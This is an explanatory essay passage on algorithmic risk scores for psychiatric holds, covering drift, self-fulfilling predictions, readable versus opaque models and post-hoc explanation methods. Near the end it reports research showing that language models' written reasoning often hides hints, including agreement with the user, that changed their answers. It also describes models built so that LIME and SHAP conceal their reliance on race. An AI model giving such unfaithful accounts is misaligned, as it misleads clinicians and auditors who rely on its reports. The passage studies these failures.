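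The paper's results table shows that the 2.6-point increase in violent-crime charges is the effect of the hold itself. Two sentences in the paper mistakenly attribute increases of about this size to a 10-point difference in physicians' commitment rates, which would make the effect of a hold far larger. In the table, a 10-point difference is associated with an increase of about 0.2 points in violent-crime charges.

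Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. Earnings fell by about $1,100 in the quarter after the evaluation, though the researchers found no significant drop among people held for five days or less. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, holds raised shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the first month, a result of borderline statistical significance. The holds did not noticeably increase outpatient treatment afterwards.

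The finding about violent-crime charges is more robust than the one about deaths. It stayed at least marginally significant in all 19 alternative analyses, while the effect on deaths lost significance in three, including one that counted deaths whether or not the person had already faced a criminal charge. But charges measure harm less directly than deaths do. If a hold makes relatives or police quicker to report someone, charges could rise without any increase in violence.

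The researchers also warn against applying the results too widely. Allegheny County commits an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, possibly in part because of a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital by a man who had previously been committed. Where physicians commit fewer people, patients in the judgment-call cases may be sicker and may benefit more from a hold. The study is a working paper with preliminary findings from one county.

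*Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* recounts how its author, a psychiatrist, at first felt sure that some hidden difference between patients must explain the result. He accepted the result after examining the study's methods and questioning Welle at length. He now advises clinicians to release a patient when their colleagues could reasonably disagree about a hold. But the study can estimate only how common these judgment-call cases are, not which patients they involve. To follow his advice, a hospital could ask a second physician to examine each patient independently and treat disagreement as a warning sign.

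He also thinks that many holds protect the physician more than the patient. A physician may be sued if someone she released dies the next day, but nobody blames her if a patient loses his home because of a hold and dies three months later. A program could make this worse, because Owen's physician would find it harder to defend releasing him after it had flagged him. She might then hold more people, even if the score were officially only advice. If the Allegheny estimates are right, holding 1,000 more judgment-call patients would lead to about 26 more people facing violent-crime charges and 10 more deaths within three months.

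It would be better to have a program that predicted how much a hold would help. That is much harder to build because it must predict each person's outcome both with and without a hold, and nobody ever sees both. Emanuel and colleagues tested whether the effect of a hold varied with a patient's predicted risk, but even with 16,630 evaluations, the results were too noisy to be useful.

### When the program changes its own results

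A program that passes every test before a hospital adopts it may become less accurate as patients, treatments and laws change, because the patterns it learned from old records can stop holding. Researchers call this drift, and it probably contributed to the decline in the Danish model's performance. Executive Order 14321 could cause drift in the United States if it leads police to bring in more people who live on the streets, since they may differ from the patients whose records were used to build a program.

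A model can also become less accurate when it is moved to another hospital. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) built models from the clinical notes of two Dutch psychiatric institutions. At their own institutions, the models predicted violence with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76. When the researchers tested each model at the other institution, the AUROCs fell to 0.72 and 0.64, according to HealthExec's *Machine learning can flag violent patients before they strike*. Only one of the eight studies in the systematic review *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence* tested its model on an independent group of patients.

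Monitoring can catch drift, but it becomes harder once physicians start acting on the program's flags. Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 people. If nobody acts on the flags, 10 of the flagged people and 45 of the other 900 have the predicted event. The hospital then starts holding everyone flagged and measures the program's accuracy again, counting the events that occur in the three months after the evaluation.

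| What happens | Flagged people with the event | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the flags | 10 | 10% | 18% |
| Holding people halves their risk | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Holding people doubles their risk | 20 | 20% | 31% |

The program appears to get worse when the holds prevent harm and better when they cause it. A hospital that looked only at these measures might switch off a program that was saving people and keep one that was hurting them. The doubled risk is plausible because it is close to what Emanuel and colleagues estimated for judgment-call cases.

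Retraining the program can make its predictions worse. If the holds worked, the new records show that the flagged patients rarely harmed anyone. A program trained on those records could classify such patients as safe, and the hospital would stop holding the people it had been helping.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that when clinicians act on a model's predictions, the model can harm a group of patients and still rank patients well afterwards, because the harm makes the predictions come true. In the paper's main example, a model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so physicians stop giving them radiotherapy. If those tumors were the ones that responded best to radiotherapy, the patients die even sooner, and the model appears to perform very well.

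They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, then using it has not changed outcomes. In the example above, the program's 10% prediction stays correct only if 10 of the 100 flagged people still have the event after the hospital holds them all, which would mean that confining them prevented no events on average.

Something similar may happen in jails. *Adverse Impacts of Mental Health Needs Assessment on Jail Outcomes* examines what happens when staff score a detainee's mental health needs as moderate or severe. The score can move a misdemeanor case to a special court docket with long delays, and it may make judges or relatives less likely to secure the person's release on bond. The researchers suggest that the longer stay, along with stigma and despair, could lead to more suicide attempts. If so, a high score would help cause the crisis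 it seemed to predict.

A hospital can guard against this by continuing to withhold the score for a randomly chosen share of patients after it adopts the program. Selective labels would still distort the program's measured accuracy in that group, because physicians would commit some of those patients anyway. But comparing outcomes between the two groups would show how the program affects patients, which its AUROC does not measure.

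### Would an explanation expose these problems?

Suppose a statistician could read the program that scored Owen and found that arriving with the police added a great deal to a patient's score. She would have good reason to ask whether police arrival indicates real danger or just reflects whom the police tend to pick up. The Toronto researchers found their disparities without an explanation of this kind, by counting errors in each group, but they first had to think of checking police arrival. An explanation could suggest a check that nobody had thought of, although it could not show whether the staff's incident reports were accurate.

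She might also suspect selective labels if fetching a weapon lowered the score, because that would suggest the developers had recorded committed patients as harmless. Correcting this would make the program less absurd, but she still could not learn what those patients would have done at home. In the example of 200 people, the true rate could still be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

An explanation would give her some warning of drift. If the program relied heavily on a phrase that appears in one hospital's forms, she could predict trouble when that hospital changed the forms or sold the program to another hospital. Routine monitoring might find the same trouble, but after the program had scored some patients inaccurately.

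Knowing why Owen's risk is high would not tell his physician whether a hold would lower it. It could even mislead her, because a clear account of why someone is dangerous is easy to mistake for a reason to confine him. Reading the program would not reveal a self-fulfilling prediction either, since the figures in the example would be the same whether the program was a points table or 600 trees. Both kinds of program would need a trial that measured what happened to patients.

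## Must accuracy be given up to get a model that people can read?

A hospital would have to test a points table as carefully as a model made of 600 decision trees, but its staff, patients and lawyers could read only the table. If both predicted equally well, the hospital would have no good reason to choose the trees. The case for opaque models therefore depends on how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a readable one.

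### How readable models produce a score

A points table gives people a few whole-number points and converts the total into a probability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces such tables back to 1928, when one for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can be prejudiced, but anyone who reads it can see the prejudice.

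Suppose Owen's hospital used this invented table to predict violence within three months:

| Item | Points | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened a particular person in the past week | 2 | 2 |
| Picked up a weapon in the past week | 1 | 1 |
| Slept under four hours a night for at least three nights | 1 | 1 |
| Suspect in a violent incident in the past ten years | 1 | 1 |
| A relative or friend will stay with the person | −1 | −1 |
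| Total | | 4 |

The hospital converts the total into a risk with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − total)). A total of 2 means a risk of 12%, 3 means 27%, 4 means 50% and 5 means 73%. Owen's risk of 50% is above the hospital's cut-off of 40%. But his physician can see that one of his points comes from the 2017 police record, so she asks him about it. If she removes that point, his total falls to 3 and his risk to 27%, below the cut-off.

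She can also see that the table has no item for medication, so she knows she has to allow for the prednisone herself, because it may have caused the sleeplessness that added a point to Owen's score. Rudin gives a similar example from sentencing. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this, though they would if they could read the model.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

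1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list's error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a form with five items. But the list gives only a yes or no, so a court deciding on commitment could not compare its answer with a "reasonable probability" of harm.

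A computer can find the rules by searching for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate (the share of past cases the list gets wrong) and a small penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult, but on the Florida data it took less than a minute.

A generalized additive model draws one curve for each factor and adds up the readings:

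g(p) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

Here p is the predicted probability, and g(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant b sets the baseline, and each f is a curve that anyone can see on a graph. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a b of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both, whose other factors add nothing, the sum is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. Some versions also include terms for pairs of factors, such as age and cancer, which people can read as colored maps.

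### Who should have to prove what

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models designed to be readable. She considers it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. When the data are records with meaningful entries, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. She had worked on applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not found a high-stakes one that needed an opaque model.

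Rudin's explanation is that a limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model. Many different models fit the data almost equally well, and if this collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. Commitment seems a promising case, because serious harm is rare and a few hundred events are too few to distinguish between many models. The argument is a reason to look for an accurate, readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin presents it as something she suspects.

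Reading a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made much larger gains by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

She considers two rules for organizations that sell opaque models. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. She concedes that the stricter rule, if applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where their models would help. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes a similar position and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

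Even someone who doubts that the trade-off is a myth could accept the milder rule. The vendor has the data and the statisticians to make the comparison with fairly little work, while Owen has no way to make it.

### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence for readable models is the pneumonia case, which began in the mid-1990s when researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each factor a weight.

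The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of these rules contained the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors, who knew the hospitals, about the link, and they suggested that prompt hospital care explained the lower risk.

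The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially prompt care, a network might classify them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

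Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others, possibly for the same reason. The original team had readable models too but had not noticed these two additional patterns, so readability helps only if someone examines the model carefully.

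Removing the asthma pattern would normally make the model look slightly less accurate on these records, because patients with asthma really did die less often in them, even though the model became safer to use. Like London, Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether a model is correct depends on its use. He considers the model with the asthma pattern left in suitable for health insurers but not for choosing treatment. An opaque commitment model might likewise be more accurate than a readable one partly because it uses patterns that a careful hospital would have removed.

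### How large is the gap?

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) lists published results for a modern additive model on three public datasets. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares four kinds of opaque model with an additive model on eight datasets. The table gives AUROCs from both papers and from the pneumonia study.

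| Source and prediction | Simple regression | Additive model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues: death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues: return to hospital within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Liyanage and Thayasivam: heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| Liyanage and Thayasivam: high income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Liyanage and Thayasivam: credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
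| Selbæk and Hammer: average of eight datasets | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.917 |

For the opaque model, the first five rows give the best opaque result listed, and the last row gives the average of four kinds of model. In the first five rows, the additive model does about as well as the opaque one or slightly better, but those figures come from people who developed or promoted additive models. Liyanage and Thayasivam took their figures from the documentation of the software that builds the additive model. When they ran the software on the heart disease data themselves, they got 0.887 instead of 0.898. Differences of 0.01 on small datasets mean very little.

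The comparison by Selbæk and Hammer is less favorable to readable models. A model with an AUROC of 0.917 ranks the wrong person higher in 8.3% of pairs, and one with 0.900 in 10%, or about a fifth more often. Their additive model used each factor separately, and they attribute the remaining gap to interactions between factors. The additive models in the other rows included some pairs of factors, which may be why they performed about as well as the less readable models.

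None of the eight datasets involves psychiatry. Three are medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), and the others concern speech sounds, chemicals, spam and the quality of red and white wine. The predicted outcome occurs in 14% to 44% of cases, far more often than suicide or serious violence. Selbæk and Hammer also built a predictor entirely from after-the-fact explanations of the opaque models, and its AUROC was 0.895. They therefore lean toward keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterwards. They accept, however, that accuracy figures cannot settle questions such as whether a decision can be contested.

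In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons at low risk of bias, but it did better in those at high risk, which suggests that poor study design explains some of the reported gaps.

In psychiatry, the Danish comparison cannot measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models, because even the simpler model was hard to read, and PRIME was compared only with a checklist meant for aggression. Rudin objects to such comparisons, asking whether it would be fair to judge readable models by comparing a 1984 method with a 2018 neural network. A fair test for commitment would compare the opaque model with the best possible readable model fitted to the same records.

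### Why notes, voices and images are harder

People have already done much of the interpretation in a table of records. An entry such as "three admissions last year" sums up hundreds of pages, and the relation between number of admissions and risk is probably simple enough to draw as a curve. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* explains that boosted trees and neural networks can capture more complicated relations when there are plenty of data, but calls it a myth that they are generally better.

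A single word, a tenth of a second of sound or one pixel in an image means almost nothing on its own. "Suicidal" appears in both "suicidal since Monday" and "denies feeling suicidal", so a model that scores the word only by how often it occurs would treat it the same way in both notes. A neural network can learn to combine words, but the combinations it learns may not match any concept people have a name for. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

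Some of the advantage on such data may not be real. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a network that seemed very good at finding high-risk pneumonia patients from chest X-rays. It had learned to recognize images from a machine in the intensive care unit, and its performance collapsed when researchers tested it elsewhere.

Rudin describes a partly readable network, built by her colleagues, that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of earlier pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks they derived it from. People can see which parts it matched, but a network still calculates how similar they are. A version for psychiatric interviews would raise a privacy problem, because explaining Owen's score might mean playing him a recording of another patient.

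A hospital could have staff or a language model extract named facts, such as "refused food for nine days", from clinical notes and enter them in a points table. The language model would be opaque, but Ruth's physician could check each fact against the note. The table would lose whatever the named facts left out, such as a change in how a patient speaks.

### Readable only in name

The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict returns to the hospital has 4,456 terms, more than any physician could read. The researchers propose showing physicians the terms that matter most for each patient, and say that often fewer than 100 matter. That is still a lot to read in an emergency department. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

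The terms can also overlap. The model gave one patient a 93% risk of returning, and the four largest terms in that prediction counted the patient's hospital stays ever, in the past 12 months, in the past six and in the past three. Together they roughly tripled the odds. If one stay recorded in the past three months belonged to somebody else, all four counts would be wrong, and a lawyer who corrected only one would leave the other three wrong.

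Even short models can be harder to interpret than they look. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read a decision tree or rule list often cannot tell exactly which facts produced a prediction. For example, the Florida rule list predicts an arrest for a 30-year-old man with five prior offenses. Someone following the rules in order would say that he is too old for the first two and that the third applies. But his age is irrelevant, because the list predicts an arrest for everyone with more than three prior offenses. For trees and rule lists, a computer can quickly find explanations that leave out such irrelevant facts.

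These are good reasons to keep a model short. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, a study of injured children, allowed fewer than ten logical steps so that clinicians could apply the rules on the spot. A hospital could test readability directly by giving physicians sample cases and asking them to work out each score and say what would change it.

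### Could people game a published table?

Patients who know what earns points may try to lower their scores without becoming any safer. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that disclosure creates a serious risk of this only under four conditions. The model must rely on imperfect signs of what matters, people must be able to change those signs, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must improve the score without improving the underlying facts.

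Few items in Owen's table meet all four. He cannot undo the threat or the hammer. If his sister really stays with him, he is probably safer, so that would not be gaming. She could promise to stay and then leave, but the hospital can phone her to check. Rudin adds that if a model is easy to game, its designers probably chose poor measures.

False reports from people who call the hotline may be a bigger problem. A relative who wants someone out of the house could learn that having a weapon adds a point to the score and claim the person has one. Keeping the model secret would not prevent this, since anyone can guess that a weapon matters, and secrecy would make the lie harder for the patient to answer.

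### What a small gap in AUROC can hide

Two models with nearly the same AUROC can make very different mistakes. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained two versions of their additive model to identify people with high incomes, and the versions had AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927. At the same cut-off, one missed 646 high earners and wrongly flagged 378 other people, while the other missed 858 and wrongly flagged 153. Much of this difference would disappear if each version had its own cut-off, so a hospital should compare models at the cut-offs it would use.

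A readable model can still be somewhat less accurate than an opaque one. Suppose a readable commitment model has an AUROC of 0.900 and an opaque one has 0.917, and 50 of every 1,000 people evaluated would harm someone. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and both models have a specificity of 90%, the opaque model catches about 38 of the 50 and the readable one about 35. To catch as many, the readable model would have to flag about 27 more people who would harm nobody. That matters a great deal if a flag leads to confinement.

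However, these figures hold only if the gap is real and would persist at a new hospital. The AUROC of the two Dutch violence models fell by 0.08 and 0.12 when researchers tested them at another institution, several times the 0.017 gap in this example. So small an advantage on one hospital's records is weak evidence that the opaque model would do better elsewhere.

### What the size of the gap means for commitment

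If the gap in accuracy is small or uncertain, a hospital has little reason to use an opaque score when deciding whom to confine. Owen would lose his best chance of spotting the 2017 entry, and his physician could no longer adjust for the steroid, even though the opaque score might be no more accurate. The hospital should at least ask the vendor to fit a readable model to the same records and report both models' missed cases and false alarms.

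A large gap would be a reason to investigate which patterns the opaque model uses. Rudin accepts that opaque models are useful for setting a performance standard, and she thinks a readable model can often capture the same patterns once researchers know to look for them. If the opaque model did better mainly on people with two emergency visits in a month, the hospital could add that item to its table. The hospital might decide against the extra accuracy if it came from using which police station had brought people in.

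An opaque model might still be more accurate than any readable one, most likely when the data are notes and recorded speech. Insisting on a readable model would then lead to some injuries and needless confinements that the opaque one would have prevented. Rudin's rules would permit the opaque model, because no readable model would perform as well, but they would not settle whether its score was a good enough reason to hold Owen.

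## Can explanations added afterwards be trusted?

If no readable model predicts as well as the 600 trees, a hospital could keep the trees and add a second program to explain their scores. Owen's physician would then see a short list of the entries that raised or lowered his score of 0.44. Researchers have devised many ways to produce such explanations, and three common ones are easiest to compare on a single case.

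Take two entries in Owen's record: the 2017 police contact, which wrongly names him as a suspect, and a prescription he did not refill. If the hospital changes only these entries and runs the program again, it gets four scores:

| Suspect in 2017? | Prescription refilled? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.44 |
| No | No | 0.19 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.36 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 |

Anyone who can run the program can fill in any row of this table without understanding the trees. But a table covering just 30 yes-or-no entries would have more than a billion rows, and Owen's record has hundreds of entries. Nobody could write out the full table, so each method summarizes it.

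### LIME: a simple formula for similar records

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It finds a simple formula that roughly matches the program's scores for records like Owen's:

1. Make thousands of copies of Owen's record, and in each copy switch off a random selection of entries.
2. Run the program on every copy.
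3. Give more weight to copies that closely resemble the real record.
4. Fit a short formula that matches the program's scores on those copies as closely as possible.
5. Report the weights in the formula.

With two entries, there are four possible copies. Suppose switching off an entry means giving it an ordinary value (no police entry, or a refilled prescription), and each change halves a copy's weight. The best formula starts at 0.132, adds 0.237 if the record names Owen as a suspect, and adds 0.067 if he did not refill the prescription. The total is 0.436, slightly below the real score. The formula cannot be exact because the police entry adds 0.25 to the real score when the prescription is unfilled and 0.21 when it is filled, but the formula must add the same amount in both cases.

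LIME's formula is meant only to show roughly how the program behaves for records close to Owen's. It isn't meant to show how the program calculates scores, or to apply to other patients. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a program's behavior is complicated even among very similar records, there may be no short formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

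LIME can expose a bad model. In one example, a program sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. LIME is also fast enough for an emergency department, since a laptop could explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

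### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the entries are the players, and the payoff is the difference between Owen's score and a starting value. The contribution of entry i is its Shapley value:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

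In this formula, n is the number of entries, S is any group of entries that excludes i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the score when the program is given only the entries in S. The sum covers every possible S. The result is the change in score when entry i is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the entries one at a time.

Two entries can be added in only two orders. If the police entry comes first, it raises the score from 0.15 to 0.36, a change of 0.21. If it comes after the prescription, it raises the score from 0.19 to 0.44, a change of 0.25. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, 0.23. The prescription adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.06. The starting value and the two contributions add up to Owen's score: 0.15 + 0.23 + 0.06 = 0.44.

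Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum, only Shapley values combine three useful properties. The contributions add up to the score, a missing entry contributes nothing, and an entry's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that entry matter more. But a Shapley value does not predict how the score will change if someone corrects the record. The police entry in Owen's record has a Shapley value of 0.23, but removing it would lower the score by 0.25.

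The result also depends on what replaces an entry when it is left out of the calculation. The example substitutes an ordinary value, but SHAP normally averages over the values of other patients. Suppose the hospital compared Owen with a group in which half the patients had a police entry like his. The entry's contribution would fall from 0.23 to 0.115, although nothing about Owen or the program had changed. A lawyer who hears that the police entry "contributed 0.115" should therefore ask which patients the hospital compared Owen with.

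### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation, such as telling Owen that he would have scored 0.19 without the police entry, needs no formula or averaging. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines it as an explanation in which some entries change while all the others stay the same. A computer usually looks for the smallest change that gives a different result, which for Owen means a score no higher than the hospital's cut-off of 0.40.

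Such a statement is exact, and anyone can check it by rerunning the program. But refilling the prescription would also have brought Owen below 0.40. Both alternatives change a single entry, so the "smallest" change depends on how one measures distance between records. Wachter and colleagues think several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the closest one.

They also stress that a counterfactual need not reflect any causal relationship in the world. In one of their examples, a man who trusts Capricorns might change his mind about a woman if he learned that she was born in June. This explains his opinion of her but isn't evidence about her honesty. Similarly, Owen's score would have been lower if he had refilled the prescription, but he might have been just as dangerous.

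### When explanations disagree

For the police entry, LIME gives 0.237, SHAP gives 0.23 and the counterfactual gives 0.25. Each method measures something slightly different, and all three numbers are correct. For real programs, the results can differ much more, including in which factors matter most.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to several models. One was a neural network trained to reproduce the COMPAS risk label, high or low, from seven facts about a defendant. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those facts in partly opposite orders. The methods tended to disagree more on more complex models and on data with more features.

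When explanation methods disagreed, data scientists had no reliable way to decide which one to trust. Of 25 interviewed, 21 said they had often met such disagreements. In a separate exercise, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten factors over 100 cases, but that LIME's top factor, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. In the study's system, a language model wrote the explanation people would read using only the top four factors. An explanation based on LIME's ranking could therefore lead with home ownership, which one based on SHAP's would omit.

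Such results do not always mean that a method has failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often calculate different quantities, and recommends checking for this before interpreting a disagreement. It also describes a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this kind can have all the properties on a short list of reasonable requirements. Some disagreement is therefore unavoidable, and a hospital has to decide which question it wants answered. If Owen's lawyer wants to know how removing the police entry would change the result, the hospital should run the program again without that entry.

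Small technical choices can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) recorded age in a dataset as a range instead of an exact number. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases the prediction stayed the same while the size of age's SHAP contribution changed substantially. The ranking of the factors barely changed, so a hospital could trust their order more than the numbers beside them. When Patel repeated the same explanation, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

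Two programs can also reach the same result in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of pairs, the models' top three factors differed by at least one, and in 8% they had none in common. If two vendors' programs both flagged Owen, one might rely mainly on the police entry and the other on his lack of sleep. Both explanations could be accurate, because each would describe how a program reached its result, not what makes Owen dangerous.

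### Hidden factors and false causes

A vendor could also use explanations to deceive a hospital. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a model that classifies people purely by race but whose LIME and SHAP explanations do not list race as important. An explanation that does not list a forbidden factor as important is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. A hospital would do better to count the model's errors in each group, as the Toronto researchers did, because that test uses the model's real predictions.

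Even an accurate explanation identifies what affected the score, which may not be what causes harm. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, notes that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but does not necessarily cause the outcome.

The police entry is especially misleading because, unlike the word "Thursday" in the Danish notes, it sounds like a cause. "Police contact, 2017: +0.23" means only that the program gives a high score to people with such entries, perhaps because police keep returning to the same neighborhoods. A physician who reads it may think Owen has a violent past.

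### Reasons written by a language model

A hospital might instead ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read Owen's notes and write an opinion. Many of these models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like the explanation that the 600 trees cannot provide.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. For example, they might say that an expert favors answer B, then check whether the model switches to B and whether its reasoning mentions the expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

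*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Among hints that influenced an answer, the worst model's reasoning acknowledged 39.7% and the best model's 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. If Owen's physician wrote "I think we should hold him" in her request, the model might simply repeat her opinion, while its stated reasons mentioned only the hammer.

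These percentages are rough, because the overall rate varied by up to 12.9 points depending on the method used to decide whether a text acknowledged a hint. In a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A judge who received only the final answer would therefore miss many of these acknowledgments.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

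A hospital could run some checks itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the facts presented as decisive in the reasoning. If the model's stated reason for holding Owen is the hammer, the hospital can delete the hammer from the notes and run the model again, and if the opinion stays the same, the hammer was not decisive.

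Other researchers try to read a model's internal calculations directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Young cites work suggesting that these calculations can contain information about whether an answer is correct that the written reasoning leaves out. Physicians might one day use such a signal to identify unreliable opinions. But detecting one piece of information inside a model is much easier than tracing everything that led it to recommend holding Owen, and a court would need something closer to the full account.

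### What happens when clinicians see explanations

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped physicians notice a program's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

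Each clinician assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray images. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses, calculated from the published changes:

| What clinicians saw | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
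| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only about two of them. That recovery may have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did reveal that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

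Later studies have mixed results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

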